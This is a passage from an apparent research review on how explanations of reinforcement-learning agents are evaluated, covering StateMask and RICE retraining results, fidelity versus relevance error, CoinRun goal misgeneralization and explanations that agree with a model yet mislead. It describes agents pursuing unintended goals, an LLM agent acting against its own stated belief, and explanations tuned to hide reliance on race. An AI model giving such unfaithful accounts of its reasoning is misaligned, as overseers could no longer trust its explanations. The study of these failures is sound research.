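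RICE does this by starting some training episodes partway through, from the state that the mask ranks as most critical, and the rest from the normal beginning. The agent also gets a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. As a control, Cheng and colleagues used the same procedure but replaced the critical states with randomly chosen states that the agent had visited. The table gives the final rewards, with standard deviations in brackets. The last column is the improvement from random states as a share of the improvement from states chosen by the mask.

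| Task | Before retraining | Random states | Marked states | Share gained without the mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d (walking robot) | 3,768.79 | 3,969.64 (6.38) | 3,982.79 (3.15) | 94% |
| HalfCheetah (running robot) | 2,024.09 | 2,132.01 (0.76) | 2,138.89 (3.22) | 94% |
| Hopper (hopping robot) | 3,559.44 | 3,648.98 (39.06) | 3,663.91 (20.98) | 86% |
| Reacher (robot arm) | −5.79 | −3.11 (0.42) | −2.66 (0.03) | 86% |
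| Malware mutation | 42.20 | 48.60 (7.60) | 57.53 (8.71) | 42% |
| Selfish mining (cryptocurrency) | 14.36 | 15.09 (0.28) | 16.56 (0.63) | 33% |
| Simulated driving | 10.30 | 11.72 (1.77) | 17.03 (1.65) | 21% |
| Cage Challenge 2 (network defence) | −23.64 | −25.94 (2.34) | −20.02 (0.32) | none |

The marked states did better in every task, but by very different amounts. In driving, the difference is 5.31 points, about three times either standard deviation. In Hopper it is 15 points, less than either standard deviation, so it could easily be chance. For the four simulated robots, random states already gave at least 86% of the improvement. Perhaps one restart point is about as good as another for a running robot, which repeats much the same movement, whereas a drive through traffic has a few moments that decide whether the car crashes.

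Random restarts are also a weak baseline in some tasks. In network defence, they left the agent worse than before. In driving, ordinary further training with PPO reached 13.37, better than random restarts but well below the 17.03 reached by restarting from marked states.

The result also depends heavily on how the retraining uses the mask, so a low reward does not necessarily mean the mask is poor. When Cheng and colleagues retrained the driving agent with the same mask but restarted it only from critical states, as they had done for StateMask, its reward fell from 10.30 to 7.62. They attribute this to overfitting, in which the agent learns to handle the marked states but gets worse at reaching them from the normal start.

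The earlier experiments with StateMask had no control with random states. Cheng and colleagues retrained four weak agents from the steps marked by each of four methods. The table shows the gain in win rate in percentage points.

| Game | StateMask | Lazy gap | Value-max | EDGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 13.6 | 12.0 | 5.4 | 5.8 |
| Kick-And-Defend | 10.3 | 4.8 | 8.4 | 7.4 |
| Connect 4 | 37.6 | 36.2 | 35.8 | 24.8 |
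| Breakthrough | 69.0 | 68.8 | 65.8 | 68.4 |

StateMask ranked first each time. But in Breakthrough, all four methods gained between 65.8 and 69.0 points, with standard deviations of about 3. Most of that gain probably came from the extra training and would have appeared with almost any choice of steps.

The ranking of explainers can change with the repair method. Guo and colleagues had repaired agents by trying random actions at the critical steps of lost games and recording in a look-up table those that led to a win. When Cheng and colleagues tried this in Kick-And-Defend, no explainer produced any improvement. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, where one simulated robot tries to run past another, value-max gained 0.75 points and StateMask 0.25. With Cheng and colleagues' own retraining method, StateMask gained 2.42 points in that game and value-max 1.07.

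### What a useful mark has to get right

Retraining can succeed even if the marks are misleading, because restarting only requires a mark somewhere before the step that needs to change. For the delivery robot, maximising the return gave a mask that marked only the junction and not the robot's one mistake, taking the busy corridor. If the robot restarts at the junction, it soon reaches the corridors, tries the quiet one and learns to use it. Its on-time rate could rise from 40% to 90%, and this gain would count in the mask's favour even though the mask left the mistake unmarked.

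An explainer can also correctly mark a state as critical without helping retraining. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that a state may be critical even though the agent already takes the best action there. Restarting from that state then teaches the agent little. Correctness and usefulness for retraining are related, but neither guarantees the other.

Guo and colleagues tested the usefulness of explanations by changing what the agent sees. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, an opponent had learned to beat the runner by falling to the ground in ways that made the runner stumble. They hid the opponent from the runner at the steps each explainer had marked as critical in lost games. The runner's win rate rose by 35.3 percentage points with the steps marked by EDGE, 25.4 with the next best method and 8.5 with the worst. None of the explainers had trained on episodes with a hidden opponent, so the comparison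 avoids the circularity of StateMask's fidelity test. Measuring how much of the gain depends on which steps were marked would also require hiding the opponent at randomly chosen steps.

### When the average hides the case in question

Two scores can rank the same explainers differently even when both are reasonable. EDGE has a model that predicts the reward, so its explanations could be faithful to that model, to the game, or to both. In the supplement to *EDGE*, Guo and colleagues measure faithfulness to the model separately by keeping only the top-ranked steps of a recorded episode and checking whether the model still predicts the right result. In the game You-Shall-Not-Pass, a method based on a neural network's gradients did better than EDGE on this measure, but EDGE did better when the researchers replayed the game with random actions.

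The model behind the gradient method also shows why a good prediction score is not enough. It correctly predicted the outcome of 88.9% of the Pong test games but could not recognise losses. Even an accurate explanation of that model can't show what separates a win from a loss.

Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) found a similar reversal outside reinforcement learning. They study explanations that add up the contributions of a few features. In their example, a bank's model gives an applicant an interest rate of 8%. In the explanation, a low debt ratio contributes −3 points and a short credit history contributes +11.

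They distinguish two errors. The fidelity error is the average squared difference between the explanation's total and the model's output over many similar applicants, and is different from the fidelity score above. The relevance error covers only the applicants for whom the explanation gives the same total as for the person asking, and measures how far the model's output for them differs from that person's own rate. Someone who reads the explanation to learn what their rate depended on needs a low relevance error.

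Fidelity error and relevance error can rank two explanations differently. Suppose a bank says yes or no to 100 similar applicants, and each explanation treats 20 of them as equivalent to the person asking. Explanation A is wrong about 4 of the 100, all of them among its 20. Explanation B is wrong about 10, but only 1 is among its 20. A has the lower fidelity error (4% against 10%), while B has the lower relevance error (5% against 20%).

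Koriche and colleagues compared their two methods with LIME, a widely used method that fits a simple linear model to a complex model's outputs around one input. LIME sometimes had lower fidelity error, but their methods consistently had lower relevance error. They say LIME sometimes did better on fidelity because its explanations don't have to give the right output for the case being explained, which makes the other cases easier to fit.

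For explanations that do give the right output in that case, they prove that

relevance error ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))^k × fidelity error,

where k is the number of features in the explanation and σ sets how closely the sampled cases resemble the original. The reason is fairly simple. Each feature keeps its original value with probability 1/(1 + e^(−σ)), so all k features match with a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−σ))^k. Whenever they match, the explanation gives the original total, and both errors count the same mistakes. At worst, all of the fidelity error comes from cases with that total, and dividing by their probability gives the bound.

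With five features and σ at 3, the factor is 1.27, so a fidelity error of 0.05 guarantees a relevance error of at most 0.064. With σ at 0, every combination of features is equally likely and the factor is 32. The same fidelity error then gives a bound of 1.6, which guarantees nothing because the relevance error can never exceed 1. A good average is therefore informative about a particular case only if the averaged cases are very similar to it.

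The average over 500 episodes in the fidelity test could hide a failure in the same way. If an agent wins 95% of its games, about 25 episodes are losses. An explainer could mark the wrong steps in all 25 and still have a high average, but those are the episodes a developer would look at to learn why the agent fails. Reporting the score separately for wins and losses would reveal the problem without running more episodes.

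### Exact search in small environments

All of these scores compare explainers with each other, so the top-ranked explainer may still be poor. In a small environment, a computer can find the best possible answer and score each explainer against it.

For the fidelity test, an exhaustive search can find the most damaging window. An episode of 200 steps contains 181 windows of 20 steps. Randomising each of them 100 times takes 18,100 reruns, which is feasible in a simple game. If the most damaging window lowers the reward by 10 points on average and the explainer's window lowers it by 8, the explainer has found 80% of the possible effect. The search also uses the results of random actions, so a baseline built on it would have the same advantage as StateMask.

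Exact search can also check the training objective. If a game has few enough states, one can work backwards from its end to calculate the states in which RICE's explainer should blind the agent. This is easy for Tic-Tac-Toe against an opponent with a known policy, because the board has fewer than 20,000 arrangements. Comparing the trained mask with the exact one can separate two failures that a fidelity score alone can't. If the masks differ, training has fallen short. If the exact mask is misleading, as it was for the delivery robot, more training would not help and the objective has to change.

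StateMask's objective is harder to solve exactly, because the absolute gap depends on the average return over whole episodes and doesn't break down into a reward for each step. Trying every mask quickly becomes impractical, since there are about a million ways to mark 20 states and about 10^60 ways to mark 200, even without counting masks that blind the agent only some of the time.

Koriche and colleagues used an exact method in this way. One of their two algorithms finds the explanation with the lowest fidelity error on a sample and proves that no other is better. The other is much faster but only approximates the best explanation. The exact algorithm finished within seconds on small and medium datasets but could not prove its answers optimal on the largest. The relevance errors of the two rarely differed by more than a few hundredths, which is good evidence that the fast algorithm is nearly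 as good where the exact one can prove its answers optimal. But both algorithms target the fidelity error, and the relevance error is what matters to the reader. Koriche and colleagues prove that minimising the relevance error directly is computationally intractable in general when the model is a neural network.

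## What the objectives can and cannot say about faithfulness

Even when an exact search shows that an explainer has found the best explanation under its objective, that explanation may not match the process behind the agent's actions, because most of these objectives use no information about the agent beyond its actions and the return they earn.

### Two programs with the same moves

Suppose a program plays Tic-Tac-Toe by searching through the possible continuations of the game. Someone runs it on every position, stores its moves in a table, and writes a second program that only looks up moves. The planner and the table have the same policy. If an objective J takes nothing from the agent except its policy, then

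J(E, planner) = J(E, table)

for every explanation E. The sentence "the agent thinks several moves ahead" is true of the planner and false of the table, but it gets the same score for both. More training data or different weights would not break the tie.

If the table and the planner always choose the same actions, the explainer's training runs would match too. StateMask, by Cheng and colleagues, only queries the agent, so with the same random seed it would produce the same mask for both programs. The reward that Yang and colleagues use depends on whether a reader can infer the action, so an explanation that describes the table as planning ahead would earn the same reward as one that describes the planner that way.

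VisionMask is a partial exception, because its loss compares an action's logit across several edited images. Adding the same number to all of an image's logits leaves the action probabilities unchanged but can change this comparison. Two agents with identical policies can therefore get different scores, but only because their logits differ by such offsets.

The problem would disappear if models that made the same predictions always reasoned the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg derive a test from that assumption, under which a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same decisions. A method that correctly distinguished the planner from the table would fail this test. Jacovi and Goldberg say that researchers rely on the assumption, but they leave evaluating it to later work.

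Even if the two programs never behave differently, it matters which one an explanation describes when someone wants to change them. Correcting one entry in the table repairs only that position, but a correction to how the planner judges positions could change its moves in many others.

### A scale of what objectives detect

The planner and the lookup table are an extreme case because they behave identically. Many objectives also fail to distinguish agents that behave differently. The table of objectives is ordered by how much two agents must have in common before an objective cannot distinguish them.

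| What the two agents share | Objectives that cannot separate them | Example of a difference they miss |
|---|---|---|
| The same return under every mask | StateMask, RICE, EMAI | One robot passes a pillar on the left, the other on the right |
| The same actions in familiar states | Imitation losses for surrogate policies, predictors trained on recorded states, rewards for revealing the action | One agent follows a coin and the other goes right, but the coin always lies to the right |
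| The same actions when someone alters the inputs | VisionMask | One agent plans and the other uses a table |
| The same internal computation | Objectives that compare an explanation with the agent's internals | None in how the agents work |

The order is not perfect. StateMask's random actions take the agent into states it would rarely reach on its own, so the objective partly depends on how the agent behaves there, although only through the return. VisionMask alters images only by fading parts of them into a background, so it may miss differences that appear under other changes.

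Perfect agreement with an agent's actions in familiar states doesn't guarantee a useful explanation. A complete record of the agent's past actions matches them exactly. But according to *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026), such a record for a single CartPole run contains about 97,646 transitions, too many for anyone to read, and gives no information about states the agent never visited.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) makes a similar point about models that control robots and write out their reasoning. It checks whether each part of the written reasoning, and the final action, is consistent with what came before. A model whose reasoning produces its actions must pass these checks, but a model can also pass them if its reasoning did not influence the action.

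### The coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agents generally ignored it and continued to the end of the level.

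On the training levels, "the agent goes to the coin" and "the agent goes right" imply the same actions. A surrogate policy built on either rule would match the agent equally well, and a reader would make the same predictions from either one.

Langosco and colleagues treat a goal as a reward function R that the agent appears to maximise, and infer it from an episode τ with Bayes' rule:

p(R | τ) ∝ p(τ | R) × p(R).

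An agent's goal might be to reach a coin or to go right. If each training episode is equally likely under both goals, a thousand episodes leave the relative probability of the two goals unchanged. But if the agent walks past the coin in a single altered level, and this has a probability of 90% under the goal of going right and 5% under the goal of reaching the coin, that one episode multiplies the odds in favour of going right by 18. In practice the calculation quickly becomes intractable, and Langosco and colleagues carried it out only in a small grid world.

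*CoinRun* (2023), a paper by another group, repeated the CoinRun experiment. When the coin was moved, the group's agent got it in 59.13% of levels, while a program that chose at random among three rightward moves got it in 55.50%. The group suggests that the agent's small advantage came from avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. But Langosco and colleagues found that their agents missed the coin less often than a policy that could not see it would have, so the coin may have had some influence on their agents' behavior.

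Moving the coin rules out one explanation but leaves others. The agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level instead of just going right. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent went through it and kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall.

The agent's value estimates suggested a different goal from its actions. The estimates were highest just before the wall and did not discernibly change when a coin was visible. An explainer that uses value estimates to measure importance, as some of StateMask's competitors do, could therefore describe a goal that the agent does not act on.

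Including a few altered levels in the explainer's training data may not be enough. Suppose an agent always goes right, and the coin is out of place in 2% of levels. If "goes to the coin" and "always goes right" imply different actions at half of the steps in those levels, the false explanation would still match 99% of the agent's actions. If it were also shorter or sounded more natural than the true one, it would score higher overall whenever its readability advantage outweighed one percentage point of agreement.

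Explanations that give a reason can fail in the same way. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent needed keys to open chests and earned a reward only for opening chests. It learned in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where "It collects keys in order to open chests" would have described its behaviour well. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, however, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

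### Perfect agreement with the wrong inputs

Correlated inputs allow the same error in simpler models. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) proves that an explanation can agree perfectly with a classifier and still mislead its users. The proof uses two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that are always equal. The classifier outputs 1 if x₂ ≥ 0, and the explanation is that it outputs 1 if x₁ ≥ 0. The two always agree on real data, but the explanation hides the classifier's use of x₂, which is a problem if people consider x₂ an unacceptable basis for the decision.

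If the correlation isn't perfect, an explanation that avoids the unacceptable inputs may lose some agreement. Lakkaraju and Bastani show that its disagreement with the classifier need be no larger than

L + 2ε_R + ε_A.

L is how often the best unrestricted explanation disagrees with the classifier. ε_R is how often the classifier disagrees with the best substitute that avoids certain inputs, and ε_A is the extra error from explaining this substitute without those inputs. If L is 1%, ε_R is 2% and ε_A is 0, some misleading explanation disagrees with the classifier in at most 5% of cases.

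The researchers then trained a classifier on records of about 32,000 defendants to predict whether someone released on bail would flee or commit another crime. The classifier used race and gender, which law students had named as the features it should use least. The students had named earlier jail terms and missed court dates as the features it should use most. The researchers generated explanations with an objective that rewarded agreement with the classifier and readability. For the most misleading explanation, they excluded race and gender and added a reward for including the features that the students wanted.

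| What participants saw | Agreement with the classifier | Participants who would trust it |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier's own rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender and the wanted features | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these features | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with the wanted features only | 98.2% | 88% |

Only about ten of the 41 participants saw each version, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between 10% and 88% is too large to be due to chance. The explanation that gained the most trust had only 0.7 points less agreement than the one that revealed race and gender. If an explainer's objective included a term for how convincing people find the text, even a small weight on that term could lead the explainer to produce the misleading version.

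Changing only a defendant's recorded race would have exposed the classifier's dependence on it. Agreement on ordinary records cannot replace this test on altered inputs.

### Claims about behaviour and claims about reasons

None of this counts against an explanation that only makes a claim about behaviour. Running the masked agent tests what a time-step mask implies, and if the return does not drop, the claim is true of both the planner and the table, whatever their internals. The same applies to an input mask that implies only that the agent would take the same action if everything else in the image became background.

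When a mask-based explanation labels a step "critical", readers may conclude that the agent recognises the step's importance. A mask cannot support that conclusion, because a step can determine the return whether or not anything in the agent's network represents that importance.

How well experiments can support a claim about an agent's goal depends on what "goal" means. Langosco and colleagues use the word for a pattern of behaviour that seems to aim at something. In that sense, the experiments that move the coin and remove the wall give good evidence about the agent's goal. If "goal" instead means a representation inside the agent that steers its actions, the same experiments make some hypotheses more likely but cannot confirm one, because a large enough lookup table could produce the same behaviour.

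Rewarding faithful explanations of an agent's beliefs is harder still. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) analyses 200 episodes in which a language model moves through a grid world. In three of the failures, the model correctly reported that its chosen direction was blocked and went that way anyway. These examples were hand-picked, so they don't show how often this happens, but they are a problem for any reward based on how well an explanation reveals the action. A reader who learns that the agent had registered the wall would expect it to turn, so including this information would lower the explainer's reward even if it is true.

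Some researchers reply that an explanation doesn't need to match the agent's process. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) concede that their explanations are not guaranteed to match it, but argue that an explanation only has to be faithful enough to be useful. People predict the behavior of pets and other people using mental models that are not fully accurate, and these models still help them plan.

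This defence is good for someone who has to work alongside a robot that behaves as usual, but weaker for someone who wants to know why the robot fails or what it will do in a new building. Jacovi and Goldberg also think perfect faithfulness is unattainable, because any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out. They propose grading faithfulness by task or by region of the input space. On that view, "goes to the coin" is good enough for levels with the coin at the end and useless for the others.

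They also warn against treating usefulness as evidence of faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when a model's answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the more sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

### Right action, wrong reason

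*Understanding Your Agent* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) found this gap in explanations of agents in a simulated search-and-rescue task with 20 rooms, where an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. The agents followed one of three strategies: explore every room before doing anything else, deal with rubble and victims as soon as they find them, or ignore both and walk a fixed route. Because the researchers knew the strategies, they could check the reasons in an explanation as well as its predictions.

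A language model wrote the explanations. In one version it received a sample of the agent's states and actions, in another it received no information about the agent's behaviour, and in a third it received the path to the current action through a decision tree trained to imitate the agent. It then predicted the agent's next action and gave a reason for it. The researchers graded 20 cases for each version by hand. The table shows the results for the agents on a fixed route.

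| Information about the agent | Strategy identified | Next action predicted | Reason for next action identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path from the decision tree | 80% | 40% | 25% |
| Sample of states and actions | 5% | 65% | 0% |
| None | 0% | 35% | 0% |

With the sample, the language model identified the agent's repeated north-south movement and excluded moves that would leave the map. This led to the right action in 13 of 20 cases according to the paper's table, although the text gives 60%. But the model's explanations treated the agent as trying to reach rubble or victims, and they never gave the right reason for the next action.

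A reward for correct predictions would therefore favour the sample over the decision tree. The difference in correct actions (13 to 8) could be due to chance, but the difference in strategy (1 to 16) could not.

The reverse also happened when an agent that dealt with rubble and victims at once was about to reach its target. Explanations based on the decision tree identified its strategy in every case, but the language model predicted only 40% of its next actions from them, compared with 75% from explanations based on the sample. The decision path contains only the tests behind the current action, which help little in predicting what the agent will do once it has reached its target and needs a new one. A reward for predicting the next action would penalise these explanations even though they were about the current action.

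Zhang and colleagues' study is limited as evidence about trained explainers in two ways. The language model could still draw on the sample when it predicted the action, so the prediction didn't have to come from the explanation. They also prompted the language model rather than training it with a reward. Training would presumably strengthen whatever raises the score, but they didn't test this.

The 2025 paper reports the same results along with a new study of 29 people. With explanations based on the decision tree, participants' odds of correctly predicting the agent's next action were 14 times as high as with explanations based on the sample, and four times as high as with no explanation. Yet Zhang and colleagues found no significant preference for the more helpful explanations over the sample-based ones. Some participants knew that the sample-based explanations did not fit the agent's strategy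 but liked them at least as much, because they could have been true of a different agent. False statements in the explanations did not significantly affect predictions, and participants could not reliably spot them.

Other evidence comes from agents with different goals. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a test where people use an explanation to identify which of several known rewards an agent learned from. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test with 100 people and four agents that play Ms. Pac-Man. One agent had learned to eat dots, another to eat energy pills and ghosts, a third to survive, and the fourth to lose its lives quickly.

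One type of explanation stated the agent's next action, which earns the highest possible score on any measure of action agreement. People who read it identified the agent's goal in 28.7% of cases, compared with 25% for guessing, and their accuracy fell as their confidence rose. With maps of the pixels that most influenced the next action, accuracy was 22.5%. With a forecast of the agent's rewards over the next 40 steps, it was 34.9%, mostly because the agent whose goal was to die was the only one with negative rewards. Accuracy was highest, at 53.0%, with videos of what the agent had done in a similar situation during training.

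These results show how little an agent's next action can convey about its goal. But Towers and colleagues count the reward used in training as the correct answer. In CoinRun that answer would have been "get the coin", and a participant who correctly concluded that the agent had learned to go right would have been marked wrong. The four agents may have learned their intended goals, but confirming this would require testing them on altered levels like those Langosco and colleagues used.

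### Agents with a known mechanism

The most direct test of an explainer is to apply it to an agent whose decision rule is known. For example, one could program a Pong agent to follow the opponent's paddle, train an explainer on it, and judge the explainer by whether its explanation points to that paddle or to the ball, regardless of its agreement score.

Zhang and colleagues used known strategies in this way, and the decision tree in their method was a trained surrogate. The closest test of an explainer trained by reinforcement learning is Zhu and colleagues' experiment with artificial choices, where the predictions were good but the explanations favoured the wrong mechanisms. None of the experiments with StateMask, RICE or VisionMask discussed so far used an agent with a planted rule. Such a test is also imperfect, because a hand-written program may be easier to explain than a neural network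 that learned the same behaviour.

Another test uses two agents with equal outputs and different mechanisms, such as the planner and the table. Readers get both explanations and match them to the agents. If the explainer only sees behaviour, readers will be right half the time, so the matching score is informative only for explainers that use the agent's internals. The test can also expose explanations that claim too much, because an explainer that describes both agents as planning ahead must be wrong about one of them.

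Pairs of agents that behave differently only in unfamiliar states would be more practical. Langosco and colleagues found that putting the coin in a random place in 2% of training levels made agents much more likely to pursue it. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent that had trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find coins anywhere. On levels with the coin at the far end, such an agent should behave much like one that only goes right. Researchers could train one explainer for each agent on those levels, then check whether the explanations differ. If the explanations are the same, researchers could add levels with the coin elsewhere and see how many it takes for them to differ.

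None of the trained-explainer experiments described so far used such pairs. However, Jacovi and Goldberg cite work in language processing in which researchers trained models to copy another model's outputs while producing different explanations.

### Altered states and scrambled weights

Asking a reader to predict the agent's actions in altered states is easier because it doesn't require knowing the agent's mechanism. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) introduces a benchmark of this kind for agents in Crafter, an open-world survival game. A language model reads an explanation and predicts what the agent will do in an unseen state. The benchmark is meant to favor explanations that describe a particular agent's preferences over those that contain general knowledge about Crafter.

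New test states can separate rival explanations only if the explanations imply different actions in those states. A thousand new CoinRun levels with the coin at the right-hand end, for example, would not separate "the agent goes to the coin" from "the agent goes right". Someone therefore has to think of the rival explanations before choosing the test states.

Trained explainers have passed weaker versions of this test. VisionMask was scored using edited images, but nobody had to predict the agent's action from the mask. Pres and colleagues checked their trained rules against a model's responses to new requests, but that model was explaining its own behavior.

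Another test is to replace the agent's network weights with random numbers and retrain the explainer. If the explanation hardly changes, it probably describes the game or the explainer's biases rather than the agent. The language model in the search-and-rescue study had this fault. Without information about the agent, it tended to default to describing an agent that dealt with rubble and victims immediately. In states that fitted two strategies, it identified the strategy in 70% of cases when this default was correct and in none when the agent was exploring instead.

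A changed explanation would prove much less than an unchanged one, because scrambling the weights also changes the agent's actions, and even an explainer that has no information about the agent's internals should respond to that. None of the experiments with trained explainers discussed so far included this test. It would be easy to run on a text explainer, and it could show how much of the text comes from the language model's prior knowledge of what a sensible agent would do.

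### Rewards that reach inside the process

When a model explains its own decisions, a reward can at least check whether the written reasoning affects them. *Why2Speak* (2026) trains a model that reasons in writing before deciding whether to intervene. Its reward is

1 × (1 + 0.3 × dep)

for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one. Here dep is 1 if the model decides differently when it completes its reasoning than when someone cuts the reasoning short, and 0 otherwise. A correct decision therefore earns 1.3 if it depended on the rest of the reasoning, and 1 if it didn't.

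This bonus rewards an effect of the text, which agreement does not measure, but it doesn't guarantee that the stated reasons are the real ones. A model could earn it by leaving its decision to the last sentence, whatever it wrote before. The evaluation in *Why2Speak* therefore includes other tests, such as replacing the reasoning with neutral filler and reading the model's decision from its internal activations at different points. The reward does not use these activations, so the model does not learn to satisfy that test directly.

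A separate explainer cannot earn a bonus for text that affects the agent's action, because it writes the text after the agent has acted. Rewarding it for describing the agent's process would require comparing its claims with measurements of the agent's internals. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* makes this comparison for language models.
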